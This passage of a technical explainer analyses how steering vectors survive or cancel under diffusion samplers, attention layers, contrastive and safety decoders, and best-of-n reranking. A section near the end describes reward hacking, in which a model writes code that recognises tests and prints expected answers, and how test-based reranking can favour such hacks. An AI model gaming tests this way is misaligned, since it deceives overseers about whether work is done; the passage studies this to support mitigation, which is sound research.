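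Practical samplers often take much larger steps. *CASL* (2026), a study of interpretable features in diffusion models, ran Kwon and colleagues' method for comparison. In its schedule, $\beta$ rose from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 training steps, and its sampler covered that range in 50 steps. A sampler step that starts at a signal level of 0.50 raises it to about 0.55 and leaves about −0.07 of the shift, a hundred times as much as in the theorem's example.

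### Shifting only the clean-image term

Kwon and colleagues proposed the asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp) as a remedy. It uses the shifted prediction in the clean-image term and the original prediction in the noise term, so the noise term no longer opposes the shift. In the worked step, this changes the multiplier from −0.028 to −0.721, about 25 times as large. The network must run twice at every edited step, because the sampler needs predictions with and without the intervention.

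Kwon and colleagues edited images by steering the deepest and most compressed layer of the network, whose activations they named h-space. To find the vector for a smile, they trained a small auxiliary network using CLIP, a model that measures how well images and texts match. The training pushed the estimated clean image along the direction from "face" to "smiling face" in CLIP's representation. They applied the vector only early in sampling, when the model settles an image's broad content.

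Eighty people compared Asyrp's edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole image model for each edit. They preferred Asyrp overall in 94.9% of choices for familiar changes to faces, such as smiling, 63.1% for changes outside the model's training data, such as turning a person into a Neanderthal, and 76.8% for churches. The survey shows that Asyrp makes good edits, but not that the asymmetry is necessary, because DiffusionCLIP differs from Asyrp in almost every respect.

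Kwon and colleagues tested the cancellation directly by adding random noise, instead of a meaningful vector, to the prediction. The finished picture looked identical to the original when they added the noise in both terms, but it degraded easily when they added it only in the clean-image term. This difference is expected from the coefficients, but random noise is an easy case for cancellation, for reasons that become clear over many steps.

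### Small remainders over many steps

Dividing the DDIM update by $\sqrt{a_{t-1}}$ makes it much simpler. Write $\bar{x}_t = x_t/\sqrt{a_t}$ for the rescaled image and $\sigma_t = \sqrt{(1-a_t)/a_t}$ for the ratio of noise to signal. The update becomes

$$\bar{x}_{t-1} = \bar{x}_t + (\sigma_{t-1} - \sigma_t)\,\epsilon$$

$\epsilon$ now appears once instead of twice. In the worked step, $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.961, so the coefficient of $\epsilon$ is −0.039. Multiplying by $\sqrt{0.52}$ to undo the rescaling gives −0.028 again.

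This small coefficient multiplies the network's entire prediction as well as the shift. If it made the shift negligible, it would make the prediction negligible too, and the sampler could never turn noise into a picture. The coefficient is small because the sampler is designed to change the image a little at each step.

Now add the same $\delta$ at every step and suppose, for the moment, that the network's own predictions stay the same. The changes form a sum in which neighbouring terms cancel:

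$$\sum_t (\sigma_{t-1} - \sigma_t)\,\delta = (\sigma_{\text{end}} - \sigma_{\text{start}})\,\delta = -\sigma_{\text{start}}\,\delta$$

The ratio $\sigma$ is zero for a finished image. The result does not depend on the number of steps, because taking more steps makes each change proportionally smaller. The next table applies this result to a shift that starts at a signal level of 0.50, where $\sigma = 1$, and continues through equal steps in $\sigma$ to the end.

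| Where the shift enters | One step, 0.50 to 0.52 | Total over 40 steps | Total over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-image term only | $-0.721\delta$ | $-20.5\delta$ | $-500.5\delta$ |
| Noise term only | $+0.693\delta$ | $+19.5\delta$ | $+499.5\delta$ |
| Both terms | $-0.028\delta$ | $-\delta$ | $-\delta$ |

The total shift is the same at any number of steps with the ordinary sampler, but grows with the number of steps in Asyrp. Kwon and colleagues trained their edits with 40 steps and made the final images with 1,000, so they divided the vector by 25 to compensate. They report that the edits stay similar at different step counts if the sum of the vectors stays the same, as one would expect if the contributions accumulate.

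The table also suggests why shifting both terms can seem to do nothing. A vector tuned for Asyrp in 40 steps would be about 20 times too weak for the ordinary sampler. If a developer tuned a safety vector under Asyrp and then moved it to standard image software, its effect could cancel out unnoticed. A stronger vector does have an effect here, unlike in the earlier language-model example.

The shifts add up fully only if they point in a consistent direction. Kwon and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. The best vectors for different steps resembled one another, and a single vector averaged over the steps produced nearly the same edits. But these vectors act on activations, and the network could still convert them into different changes in the predicted noise at each step. Random noise drawn independently at each of 40 equal steps accumulates to only about a sixth of the total that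 a steady shift of the same size would reach.

### The network's reaction to a displaced image

The calculation so far leaves out the network's response. The first shifted step slightly displaces the image, and the network receives this displaced image as its next input. It may remove part of the displacement as noise or preserve it as part of the picture.

A simple model shows which to expect. Assume that real images follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $c$ along the direction of the shift, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the rescaled image moves by $u$, an ideal network changes its noise prediction by

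$$\frac{\sigma u}{c^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The sampler then subtracts part of the displacement. With many small steps, the displacement left in the finished image is

$$-\,c\,\operatorname{arsinh}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{start}}}{c}\right)\delta$$

For $\sigma_{\text{start}} = 1$, where the plain sum gave $-\delta$, the formula gives:

| Spread of real images along the shift, $c$ | Share of the shift that survives |
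|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 30% |
| 0.01 | 5% |

The network preserves a shift in directions along which real images vary a lot and corrects it in directions along which they barely vary. Photos of faces vary in age and expression, so shifts in those directions should survive. Random speckle lies mostly in directions along which photos vary very little, so the network removes it. The random-noise test by Kwon and colleagues would therefore have given nearly the same result even if they had used the same speckle at every step.

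The reaction matters more when the shift starts earlier. At the start of the schedule in *CASL*, $\sigma$ is about 157, so the plain sum would be $-157\delta$, but for $c = 1$ the formula gives about $-5.8\delta$.

Real images aren't Gaussian, but Wang and Vastola (2025), in *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, found that a linear Gaussian part dominates what trained diffusion networks compute. Formulas based on this part could replace the first 20–30% of sampling steps without loss of quality. The Gaussian model doesn't describe how a vector in h-space changes the predicted noise, so the percentages in the table illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how strong any particular edit will be.

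### The reply, and what later work made of it

Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*. They added vectors in the h-space of a face model and used the shifted prediction in both terms, which required one run of the network per step instead of two. They found that Asyrp amplifies edits but that editing works without it, and that adjusting the scale of the vector gave very similar results.

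That comparison shows pictures side by side, without scores. But the edits in their main experiments, all made without Asyrp, were large enough to measure. An age vector changed CLIP's age score by an average of 0.74, and a smiling vector changed the smile score by 0.26. The vectors weren't very selective, and the smiling vector also changed the glasses score by 0.29.

Most of these results come from a version of the sampler that adds fresh random noise at each step. This version gives the predicted noise a smaller weight in the noise term, so less of the shift cancels. In the worked step, the remainder roughly doubles, from −0.028 to −0.055, but this would make little difference if the cancellation were otherwise nearly complete. Haas and colleagues also showed a smile edit with ordinary DDIM, without the random noise and with both terms shifted. That example contradicts the claim that shifting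 both terms leaves the image the same. The constant vectors of Meral and colleagues also changed images strongly without an asymmetric update, although with a model that predicts velocity.

The theorem is right about one step, but the conclusion about the finished image doesn't follow from it. Much of the later literature still adopted the remedy. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) builds on Asyrp, and *FLUID* (2025), a method for disguising the identity of faces, gives the one-sided update as the formula for editing in h-space. As late as October 2026, *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues) repeated that the noise term would otherwise cancel the edit.

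A better reason to use Asyrp is that it avoids the larger h-space vector needed to shift both terms. Extrapolating from an unsteered to a steered prediction also avoids this. Large vectors have side effects. Sun and colleagues point out that adding a vector in h-space changes the overall size of the activations there. This size normally varies with the size of the activations that bypass the layer, and disturbing that relation causes visible faults. Asyrp requires a second run at every edited step, so whether to use it is a practical choice.

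In safety work, it is important to keep the vector and the update rule together. *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) learns one vector for each concept and adds it in h-space at every step to make generated images fairer or safer. The strength such a vector needs depends on whether the shift enters one term or both. With the one-sided update, it also depends on the number of steps, which many image programs let users choose. Halving the number of steps would then roughly halve the vector's effect unless the software rescales the vector.

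### An exact cancellation in attention

Attention layers move information between tokens. In cross-attention, which some image and video models use to bring in the prompt, each image token $i$ has a query $q_i$, and each text token $j$ has a key $k_j$ and a value $u_j$. The layer scores the query against every key, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

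$$m_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{q_i \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j m_{ij}\,u_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Adding the same vector $\delta$ to every text key raises all the scores for token $i$ by the same amount, $q_i \cdot \delta/\sqrt{d}$. The top and bottom of the fraction are multiplied by the same factor, so the weights don't change. (Adding a constant to all of a language model's logits has no effect for the same reason.) By contrast, a vector added to every value appears in full in the output, because the weights sum to one.

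In the sampler, a stronger shift made up for a small multiplier, but in the attention layer the multiplier is zero at any strength. Inspecting the keys would show that the intervention had moved them as intended, even though the layer's output had not changed.

Meral and colleagues, who proved this result, also tested it on Wan2.1, a video model with cross-attention. As in their image experiments, they fitted constants to imitate a version of the model improved by reinforcement learning. One constant shifted the whole text context, the vectors from which the layer computes both keys and values. Another shifted only the input to the keys. They scored the output with HPSv3, a model of human preferences.

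| Constant added to | Score gain, 64 prompts | Share of the improved model's gain, 64 prompts | Share, 128 test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text context | +1.297 | 95% | 108.4% |
| Key input only | +0.014 | 1% | −8.0% |

The 95% intervals for the key constant include zero on both sets of prompts. A poorly chosen direction is an unlikely explanation for this failure, because the team had fitted the constant for this purpose. The cancellation in Wan2.1 isn't quite exact, since the model rescales each key after computing it, and tokens with differently sized keys end up with slightly different shifts. Fitting could evidently make little use of these differences.

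The result depends on every key getting the same shift. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses joint attention, in which image tokens read from both text and image tokens. A vector added to the text keys alone doesn't cancel there, because it changes how much attention goes to the text as a whole. If an image token gives 25% of its attention to the text and the shift raises the text scores by 0.69, the odds double from 1:3 to 2:3 and the text's share rises to 40%. The text tokens still split that share in the same proportions.

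Most of the improvement from steering that model depends on image tokens attending to the steered text keys and values. When Meral and colleagues steered the model with their full set of vectors but gave the image tokens the text keys and values of the unsteered model, only 20.5% of the improvement in written text and 10.5% of the improvement in preference scores remained.

The effect of ablation also doesn't cancel exactly in most cases, because the keys usually contain different amounts of the removed direction, so their scores change by different amounts.

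The same algebra applies to self-attention in a language model. A vector added to every key would cancel and leave the attention weights unchanged, but the usual ways of steering avoid this. Contrastive activation addition leaves out the user's prompt, so only some of the keys shift. Most steering also acts on the residual stream, which supplies the values as well as the keys, and the shift in the values still changes the layer's output. If the keys are steered directly, the effect depends on when the vector is added. Many language models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. A vector added before the rotation ends up different for each token and can change the weights, while the same vector added to every key after the rotation has no effect.

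## Contrastive decoding in language models

Contrastive decoding picks each token by subtracting one set of a language model's predictions from another, so if a steering vector acts on both sets, its effect can cancel. How much of the effect remains depends on the weights in the subtraction and on where the vector enters the computation. Many contrastive decoders also filter out unlikely tokens first, which can preserve an effect that the subtraction would otherwise cancel.

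### A strong model minus a weak one

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted language models to write long passages without repeating themselves or drifting off topic. Small models make these mistakes more often than large ones. The team therefore ran a large model, the expert, next to a small model from the same family, the amateur, and scored each possible next token $y$ by

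$$\text{score}(y) = \log p_{\text{expert}}(y) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(y)$$

A token scores well if the expert gives it a much higher probability than the amateur does. In one of the paper's examples, the expert gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1 and would have repeated an earlier word, but the contrast strongly favoured "1961".

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a milder version that works directly on the logits $s$:

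$$s(y) = (1+b)\,s_{\text{expert}}(y) - b\,s_{\text{amateur}}(y)$$

At $b = 0$ this is the expert alone, and as $b$ grows the ranking approaches that of the pure log-ratio. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 51.0 to 57.7 at $b = 0.25$ but fell to 44.6 at $b = 1$. Most of the experiments used $b = 0.5$.

The weighted-sum rule gives the effect of a vector that changes a token's logit by $d$ in every pass it reaches:

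| Score | Vector in both passes | Expert only | Amateur only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | $0$ | $d$ | $-d$ |
| Log-ratio, amateur at temperature 0.5 | $-d$ | $d$ | $-2d$ |
| Expert minus half the amateur | $0.5d$ | $d$ | $-0.5d$ |
| $(1+b)$ form, $b = 0.5$ | $d$ | $1.5d$ | $-0.5d$ |

Li and colleagues set the amateur's temperature to 0.5 in their GPT-2 experiments, which doubles the amateur's logits before they are subtracted from the expert's. If a refusal vector raised the logits of refusals equally in both models, refusals would then score lower than with no steering.

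In the original set-up for contrastive decoding, the expert and the amateur differ in size, so their activations have different numbers of dimensions and a steering vector made for one doesn't fit the other. A developer is therefore unlikely to steer both by accident and would probably steer only the expert, in which case the effect would keep its strength or grow.

The risk of steering both passes is greater when they use the same network. O'Brien and Lewis found that an expert with a poor prompt can serve as its own amateur. *PruneCD* (2025) makes an amateur by skipping some of the expert's layers and runs both versions in one batch. Because the ablated version has a negative weight, the contrast strengthens whatever the skipped layers contribute. Code that steers the whole batch affects both versions, unless it adds the vector at a layer that the amateur skips. *Do We Really Need External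 Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a decoder for image-reading models in which the two branches share their early layers, so a vector added there affects both.

### The plausibility cut-off

A plain log-ratio sometimes gives nonsense a high score. In an example from Li and colleagues, the expert assigned the token "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion. The amateur's probability was tens of thousands of times smaller, so the token got the highest contrast of all. The log-ratio can also give obvious choices a low score. After "unic", both models assign "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its log-ratio is almost zero.

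To prevent both errors, the decoder first discards every token that the expert considers too unlikely compared with its favourite. With a threshold $\theta$, a token stays only if

$$p_{\text{expert}}(y) \ge \theta \, \max_{y'} p_{\text{expert}}(y')$$

Li and colleagues used $\theta = 0.1$, and O'Brien and Lewis kept the same rule and value. If the expert's most likely token has a probability of 0.70, the cut-off is 0.07. The rule then excludes a refusal token with a probability of 0.05, however high its contrastive score would have been.

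The filter uses only the expert's probabilities, so steering the amateur can't make that refusal token eligible. In the expert, a vector that raises the token's logit by 0.34 is enough to make it eligible, and whether it is chosen then depends on the contrast. A vector added to both passes can therefore change the output even under a pure log-ratio, because it changes which tokens pass the filter.

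A stronger vector can override the cancellation completely. The next table adds a cut-off of 0.1 to the earlier "Sure" or "Sorry" example of silent cancellation, with pass A as the expert.

| Added to "Sorry" in A and B | Refusals without cut-off | Refusals with cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 18% |
| 4.0 and 3.9 | 20% | 20% |
| 4.4 and 4.29 | 20% | 100% |
| 8.0 and 7.8 | 21% | 100% |

At 4.4, "Sorry" is eleven times as likely as "Sure" in pass A, so the filter discards "Sure" and leaves only "Sorry". A developer who raised the strength in small steps would see almost no effect and then, within a tenth of the original strength, a refusal every time. The numbers are invented, and a real vocabulary has more than two tokens, but any decoder with this filter has such a threshold. Li and colleagues note that when the expert is confident enough, only one candidate is left and the contrast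 has no influence.

### DoLa: a late layer minus an early one

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, removed the need for a second model. A language model's output layer normally turns the last layer's activations into logits, but it can also decode the activations of an earlier layer. The early prediction is usually a plausible but less informed guess. Asked for the capital of Washington state, the model gives "Seattle" a similar probability at every depth, while "Olympia" gains in the later layers. DoLa subtracts the early guess from the final prediction:

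$$\text{score}(y) = \log q_N(y) - \log q_M(y)$$

Here $q_N$ is the last layer's prediction and $q_M$ is that of an early layer $M$. DoLa applies the same cut-off of 0.1, based on the last layer's probabilities. For each token, it chooses as $M$ the candidate layer whose prediction differs most from the last layer's. The extra decoding increased the time per token by 1% to 8%.

This is a pure log-ratio within a single run of the network, so a steering vector can easily enter both terms. Write $h_N$ and $h_M$ for the activations in the two layers and $W$ for the output layer's matrix. Up to a constant that is the same for every token, the score is

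$$W h_N - W h_M = W\,(h_N - h_M)$$

The difference $h_N - h_M$ contains only what the layers after $M$ added to the residual stream. A vector added before layer $M$ is part of both $h_N$ and $h_M$ and drops out. What remains is the later layers' reaction to it. (Most models rescale the activations before the output layer, so the direct part doesn't cancel perfectly.)

Suppose steering before both layers raises a refusal token's logit by 2.0 in the late layer and 1.6 in the early one. The contrast keeps only the difference, 0.4. If the same vector is instead added between the two layers and still raises the late logit by 2.0, the early logit doesn't change and the contrast keeps the full 2.0. With refusals at 20% before steering, an increase of 0.4 raises them to 27% and an increase of 2.0 raises them to 65%. The cut-off depends only on the late layer, so it reflects the full 2.0 in both cases.

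Real vectors differ in how much of their effect already appears in the early layer. A vector that directly promotes words such as "Sorry" would lose most of its effect, while one that produces a refusal only after later layers process it would lose little. Developers can measure this without generating text by comparing both layers' logits with and without the vector.

Tuning DoLa for a different task can also change the result. Chuang and colleagues used validation to decide whether DoLa should select its early layer from the lower or upper half of a 32-layer model. They chose the upper half for short factual questions and the lower half for long passages and reasoning. A vector added at layer 14 comes before every candidate layer in the upper half but after most of those in the lower half, so DoLa could remove much of the vector's effect when it uses the upper half and preserve it when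 it uses the lower half.

Even within one configuration, the net multiplier can change from token to token as the selected layer $M$ changes. This selection may partly strengthen the vector's effect. DoLa picks the candidate layer that differs most from the final prediction. If some candidates come before the layer where the vector is added and some after, the earlier ones lack its effect and so differ more. Nobody seems to have measured whether steering shifts the choice of layer in this way.

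An obvious next experiment would be to combine DoLa with *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), or ITI, a steering method that pushes selected attention heads in "truthful" directions. Chuang and colleagues compared the two but didn't combine them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LLaMA-7B scored 26.9 on a combined measure of truthful and informative answers. DoLa raised this to 40.8 and ITI to 43.5. The sum of these gains would be a poor estimate of the combined effect, because DoLa subtracts some of the change ITI makes to heads in layers before $M$, but leaves changes to heads after $M$ at full strength.

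### Contrasting steered passes

The contrast can also be between a steered pass and an unsteered one. Wang, Belkin and Wang amplified the difference between two such passes in image models. Applied to logits, with weight $1+b$ on the steered pass and $-b$ on the unsteered pass, this method would multiply the steering effect by $1+b$. *Activation Steering Decoding* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also steers the subtracted pass, in the opposite direction, to stop vision-language models, which answer questions about images, from mentioning objects that aren't there.

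To get their vector, they had the model describe images and then subtracted its average activations in sentences that mentioned absent objects from those in accurate sentences. One pass adds this vector and the other subtracts it:

$$s = (1+b)\,s_{+} - b\,s_{-}$$

The negative weight reverses the push in the negative pass, so the effects of the two passes add up. The best reported setting used a strength of 0.2 in the positive pass and 0.4 in the negative pass. If logits responded in proportion to strength, the total would be $0.2(1+b) + 0.4b = 0.2 + 0.6b$. At $b = 1$, that would match direct steering at a strength of 0.8, although neither pass would be steered at a strength above 0.4.

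This appears to be a real advantage, because direct steering broke down well before 0.8. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. The questions come from the three image collections.

| Collection | Unsteered accuracy | Gain from contrasting steered passes | Direct steering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.13% | +2.88 points | At most +1.8 points |
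| A-OKVQA | 78.99% | +6.11 points | Smaller gains; about −3 points at strength 0.5 |
| GQA | 76.60% | +6.89 points | Smaller gains; about −3.5 points at strength 0.5 |

The COCO comparison slightly favours the contrast, because Su and colleagues could choose its best result from many combinations of two strengths, but had only a few settings to choose from for the single-strength method. This advantage is too small to explain the gaps on the other two collections. A contrastive baseline without steering gained only 0.03 points on COCO. The share of full descriptions that mentioned at least one absent object fell from 51.0% to 40.0%, while the share of real objects mentioned fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

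Steering the positive pass too strongly still lowered the score, by 2.71 points at a strength of 0.5, but steering the negative pass at that strength did no comparable harm. One likely reason is that the positive pass has the larger weight, so the decoder magnifies its errors more.

Because the two passes received opposite vectors, the experiment doesn't test silent cancellation.

*The Hidden Life of Tokens* (2025) also combines steering with early-layer predictions in vision-language models, but uses the early layers to promote tokens instead of penalising them. If both predictions have positive weights, steering effects that shift them in the same direction can't cancel. The method reduced hallucination in open-ended answers by about 40% on average and outperformed earlier methods under three decoding strategies.

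### Safety decoders

Some decoders use the subtraction itself as a safety control. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, run a model once with a normal safety prompt and once with a reversed prompt that encourages harmful answers, then subtract $b$ times the second set of logits from the first. This raised safety scores, as judged by ChatGPT, by up to about 14 points on two Alpaca models (early open chat models).

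Adding a refusal vector to this decoder could easily backfire. Both passes use the same network, so by default the vector enters both. If it changes both passes equally, the decoder multiplies that change by $1-b$, which halves the effect at $b = 0.5$. The reversed pass is supposed to produce harmful answers for the decoder to penalise, so once steering makes that pass refuse, the decoder penalises refusals. The published algorithm has no plausibility cut-off, so a stronger vector wouldn't trigger the sudden recovery described above.

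In a pilot study, *CARE* (2025) used the same formula with two models, subtracting the logits of an uncensored version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from those of the standard version. Activations in such closely related models have the same length, so a steering vector made for one would fit the other. If a developer steers both models equally, the multiplier is again $1-b$.

In *SafeInfer*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing steering inside a safety decoder. They made a steering vector from examples of safe answers to unsafe questions and added it to one layer of Llama-2-7B-chat. They also fine-tuned a second model on harmful answers and used its predictions to penalise harmful tokens. They tested each part alone and both together. The figures are the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully.

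| Test set | Neither | Steering | Contrast | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 12.50 | 4.00 | 5.50 | 3.00 |
| AdvBench | 20.00 | 14.62 | 1.92 | 2.69 |
| HEx-PHI | 49.09 | 23.64 | 5.45 | 3.64 |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.55 | 19.92 | 2.34 | 1.94 |
| TechHazardQA | 43.00 | 45.57 | 8.85 | 6.14 |
| HarmEval | 21.63 | 14.55 | 1.82 | 1.09 |

Most of the improvement came from the contrast. Adding steering to it improved results on five of the six sets, by 0.4 to 2.7 points, but worsened them on AdvBench by 0.77 points, or about four of its 500 requests. On HEx-PHI, steering reduced harmful answers by 25 points on its own but by fewer than 2 when added to the contrast. Only 5.45% of answers were still harmful with the contrast alone, so steering had little left to remove, and its smaller effect need not mean that the two methods partly cancel.

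The formula also gives little reason to expect cancellation. Banerjee and colleagues subtract probabilities instead of logits. For each token, they take the higher of the steered and harmful models' probabilities, rescale these values to sum to one, and subtract $\lambda$ times the result from the steered model's probability. The steered prediction appears in both terms, but all tokens that are more likely under the steered model than under the harmful one lose the same fraction of their probability, so their ranking relative to each other stays the same. Tokens that are more likely under the harmful model lose a larger fraction. The team steered only the target model, which is the safe choice under the weighted-sum rule.

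Nobody appears to have published a direct test of cancellation in contrastive decoding. Such a test would add the same vector to the expert alone, to the amateur alone and to both, and compare the results under a pure log-ratio and the $(1+b)$ form, with and without the cut-off. For now, the zeros and minus signs in the first table of this section come from the formulas, supported indirectly by the image-model experiments on separate vectors for each pass.

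### Results on newer models

Several of the gains above come from models of 2023 or earlier, and recent comparisons are less favourable. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested the main methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TruthfulQA questions. Compared with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, the best of seven DoLa settings lowered the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 1.0 points. Contrastive decoding and ITI each lowered it by 2.0 points.

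These tests used 100 or 200 questions, and three greedy runs on 100 questions scored between 58% and 61%, so the small losses may be noise. Sun also reimplemented DoLa and ITI instead of using the original code. Still, no gain came close to the 12 to 17 points that Chuang and colleagues reported for DoLa on LLaMA. Sun tested each method separately, so the study can't show how steering and contrast interact.

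For code, results depend on the model. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight small open models to recommend software packages in four programming languages and counted the packages that don't exist. The average was 29.7% with ordinary sampling, 25.6% with greedy decoding and 38.0% with DoLa. Two DeepSeek models raised the DoLa average, with rates of up to 91.2%. Without them, DoLa averaged about 23%, compared with 29% for ordinary sampling and 22% for greedy decoding. Contrastive decoding averaged about 30% over all eight models and was not the best method in any of the 32 combinations of model and language. The study used one fixed configuration for each method, so tuning might improve these results.

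Contrastive decoding also changes how often a model declines to answer, even without steering. When Chuang and colleagues subtracted the predictions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from those of the 33-billion one, the share of "I have no comment" answers rose from 38.1% to 62.7%. The prompt itself suggested that reply, and they suspect that the larger model follows instructions better and that the contrast exaggerated this difference. When Sun raised the contrast weight from 0.1 to 2.0, informative answers similarly fell from 76% to 42%, while truthfulness stayed between 84% and 93% without a trend.

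A refusal vector tested with such a decoder could therefore seem to work when the decoder is causing the refusals. Comparing against an unsteered run with the same decoder and contrast weight separates the two effects.

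## Best-of-n reranking after steering

Best-of-n selection draws n complete outputs from a model and returns the one that a reranker scores highest. It has no weights from which to calculate a net multiplier, so the effect of steering on the final output depends on how the reranker scores the candidates. Reranking can select a rare candidate that would seldom win a vote, because a single high score is enough.

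### From the sampled rate to the returned rate

Suppose that steering cuts an unwanted behaviour from 20% of a model's samples to 2%. If the reranker always prefers that behaviour, the user receives it whenever at least one candidate shows it. With a rate of $p$ per sample, all $n$ candidates avoid the behaviour with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the returned rate is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For 16 candidates, this gives a rate of 97% before steering and 28% after it. For 64 candidates, the rate after steering is about 73%. Eleven candidates are enough to bring the steered model's rate back to 20%, the unsteered model's rate without reranking.

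If the reranker's scores don't depend on the behaviour, the rate stays at 2% however many candidates it ranks. If it always ranks candidates with the behaviour below those without it, the user receives the behaviour only when all $n$ candidates show it, which happens with probability $p^n$, where $p$ is the rate for a single candidate. Four candidates would then reduce a rate of 20% to 0.16%, even without steering.

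*Compute Aligned Training*, a 2026 paper on training models for repeated sampling, uses the first formula for the chance that at least one of several attempts at a problem is correct. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) also derives how strongly that chance responds to a small relative change in $p$:

$$\frac{n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}}{1-(1-p)^n}$$

This factor acts much like a net multiplier. For 16 candidates, it is 0.12 at $p = 20\%$ and 0.86 at $p = 2\%$. If the reranker always prefers the behaviour, the first improvements in a control therefore barely change the returned output. Halving the sampled rate from 20% to 10% lowers the returned rate only from 97% to 81%, while halving it from 2% to 1% lowers the returned rate from 28% to 15%.

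### Rerankers between the extremes

Most rerankers tend to prefer one kind of output rather than following a fixed rule. The next table adds two such cases. In both, the scores of unwanted and ordinary outputs follow normal distributions with the same spread and averages one standard deviation apart. A reranker that favours unwanted outputs by this much would choose one over an ordinary output in 76% of direct comparisons.

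| Reranker's attitude to the behaviour | Before steering, 16 candidates | After steering, 16 candidates | After steering, 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers it | 97% | 28% | 73% |
| Scores it one standard deviation higher | 56% | 8% | 13% |
| Indifferent | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Scores it one standard deviation lower | 3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Always rejects it | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

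These figures are calculations, and real scores may be distributed quite differently, but they suggest that a moderate preference can quadruple the rate that a single-sample test would report. They also show that raising n makes a control look better with one reranker and worse with another.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reranker is always optimal for best-of-n if it ranks every output exactly as the developer would want, whatever model supplies the candidates. Reranking can do harm when the score omits something the developer cares about or rewards something the developer doesn't want.

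The clearest example is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded, for instance by writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) trains a steering vector against this behaviour. Each training example pairs a piece of reasoning in which the model commits to a hack with six short alternatives in which it declines and commits to an honest solution.

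Suppose a developer steers a coding model with such a vector, samples 16 programs and returns the one that passes the most tests. On easy tasks, honest programs also pass, so the reranker does not favor hacks. On tasks too hard for the model, honest attempts fail, so the reranker picks a hacked program if there is one. Reranking would then be close to the worst case on hard tasks, and an average over easy tasks could hide the problem.

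Reranking can go wrong even when the scorer doesn't favour a particular behaviour, because picking the highest-scoring candidate also favours outputs that the scorer overrates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied this in models that control robots. ("Steering" in the title means choosing between candidate actions, not changing activations.) As the number of candidates grew, the selected ones increasingly had predicted scores that were too high. If activation steering makes unwanted outputs rare but the scorer overrates a few of them, sampling more candidates makes it more likely that one of those few is selected.

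One remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random but favours higher-scoring ones. The robot study tried four degrees of softness with 75 candidates, on 60 cases with ten repetitions each. No single setting was best on both of its measures for every type of scoring error, so the benefit was modest. Soft best-of-n looks more promising for a rare behaviour. Suppose it makes an unwanted candidate five times as likely to be picked as an ordinary one, instead of certain to be picked. With 16 candidates, the share of returned outputs that show the unwanted behaviour then falls from 28% to about 8%.

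A developer could also remove unwanted candidates before ranking the rest. If a safety classifier catches nine in ten of them, the chance that a sample is unwanted and survives falls from 2% to 0.2%, and even a reranker that always prefers the unwanted behaviour would return it only 3% of the time. This calculation assumes that the classifier's misses are independent. If it always misses the same kind of output, sampling more candidates also makes it more likely that an output of that kind gets through.

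Steering and selection can also work well together when both aim at the same goal. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) guided each step of image generation with the gradient of a trained critic, then chose the best of several images with a model of human preferences. The combination scored higher than either method alone on both image models tested. Critic guidance isn't activation steering, and the test measured preference scores instead of safety, but the result is an example of the favourable half of the table.

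### The limit on how far selection can go

Selection can only return what the model has generated, which limits how far it can shift the outputs. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact probability that best-of-n returns an output $y$. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, then

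$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

The highest score among $n$ samples is at most that of $y$ with probability $F(y)^n$. Subtracting the probability that it is strictly lower gives the probability that $y$ is selected.

Researchers often describe the overall shift by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the returned outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection made each one. Many earlier papers gave it as

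$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

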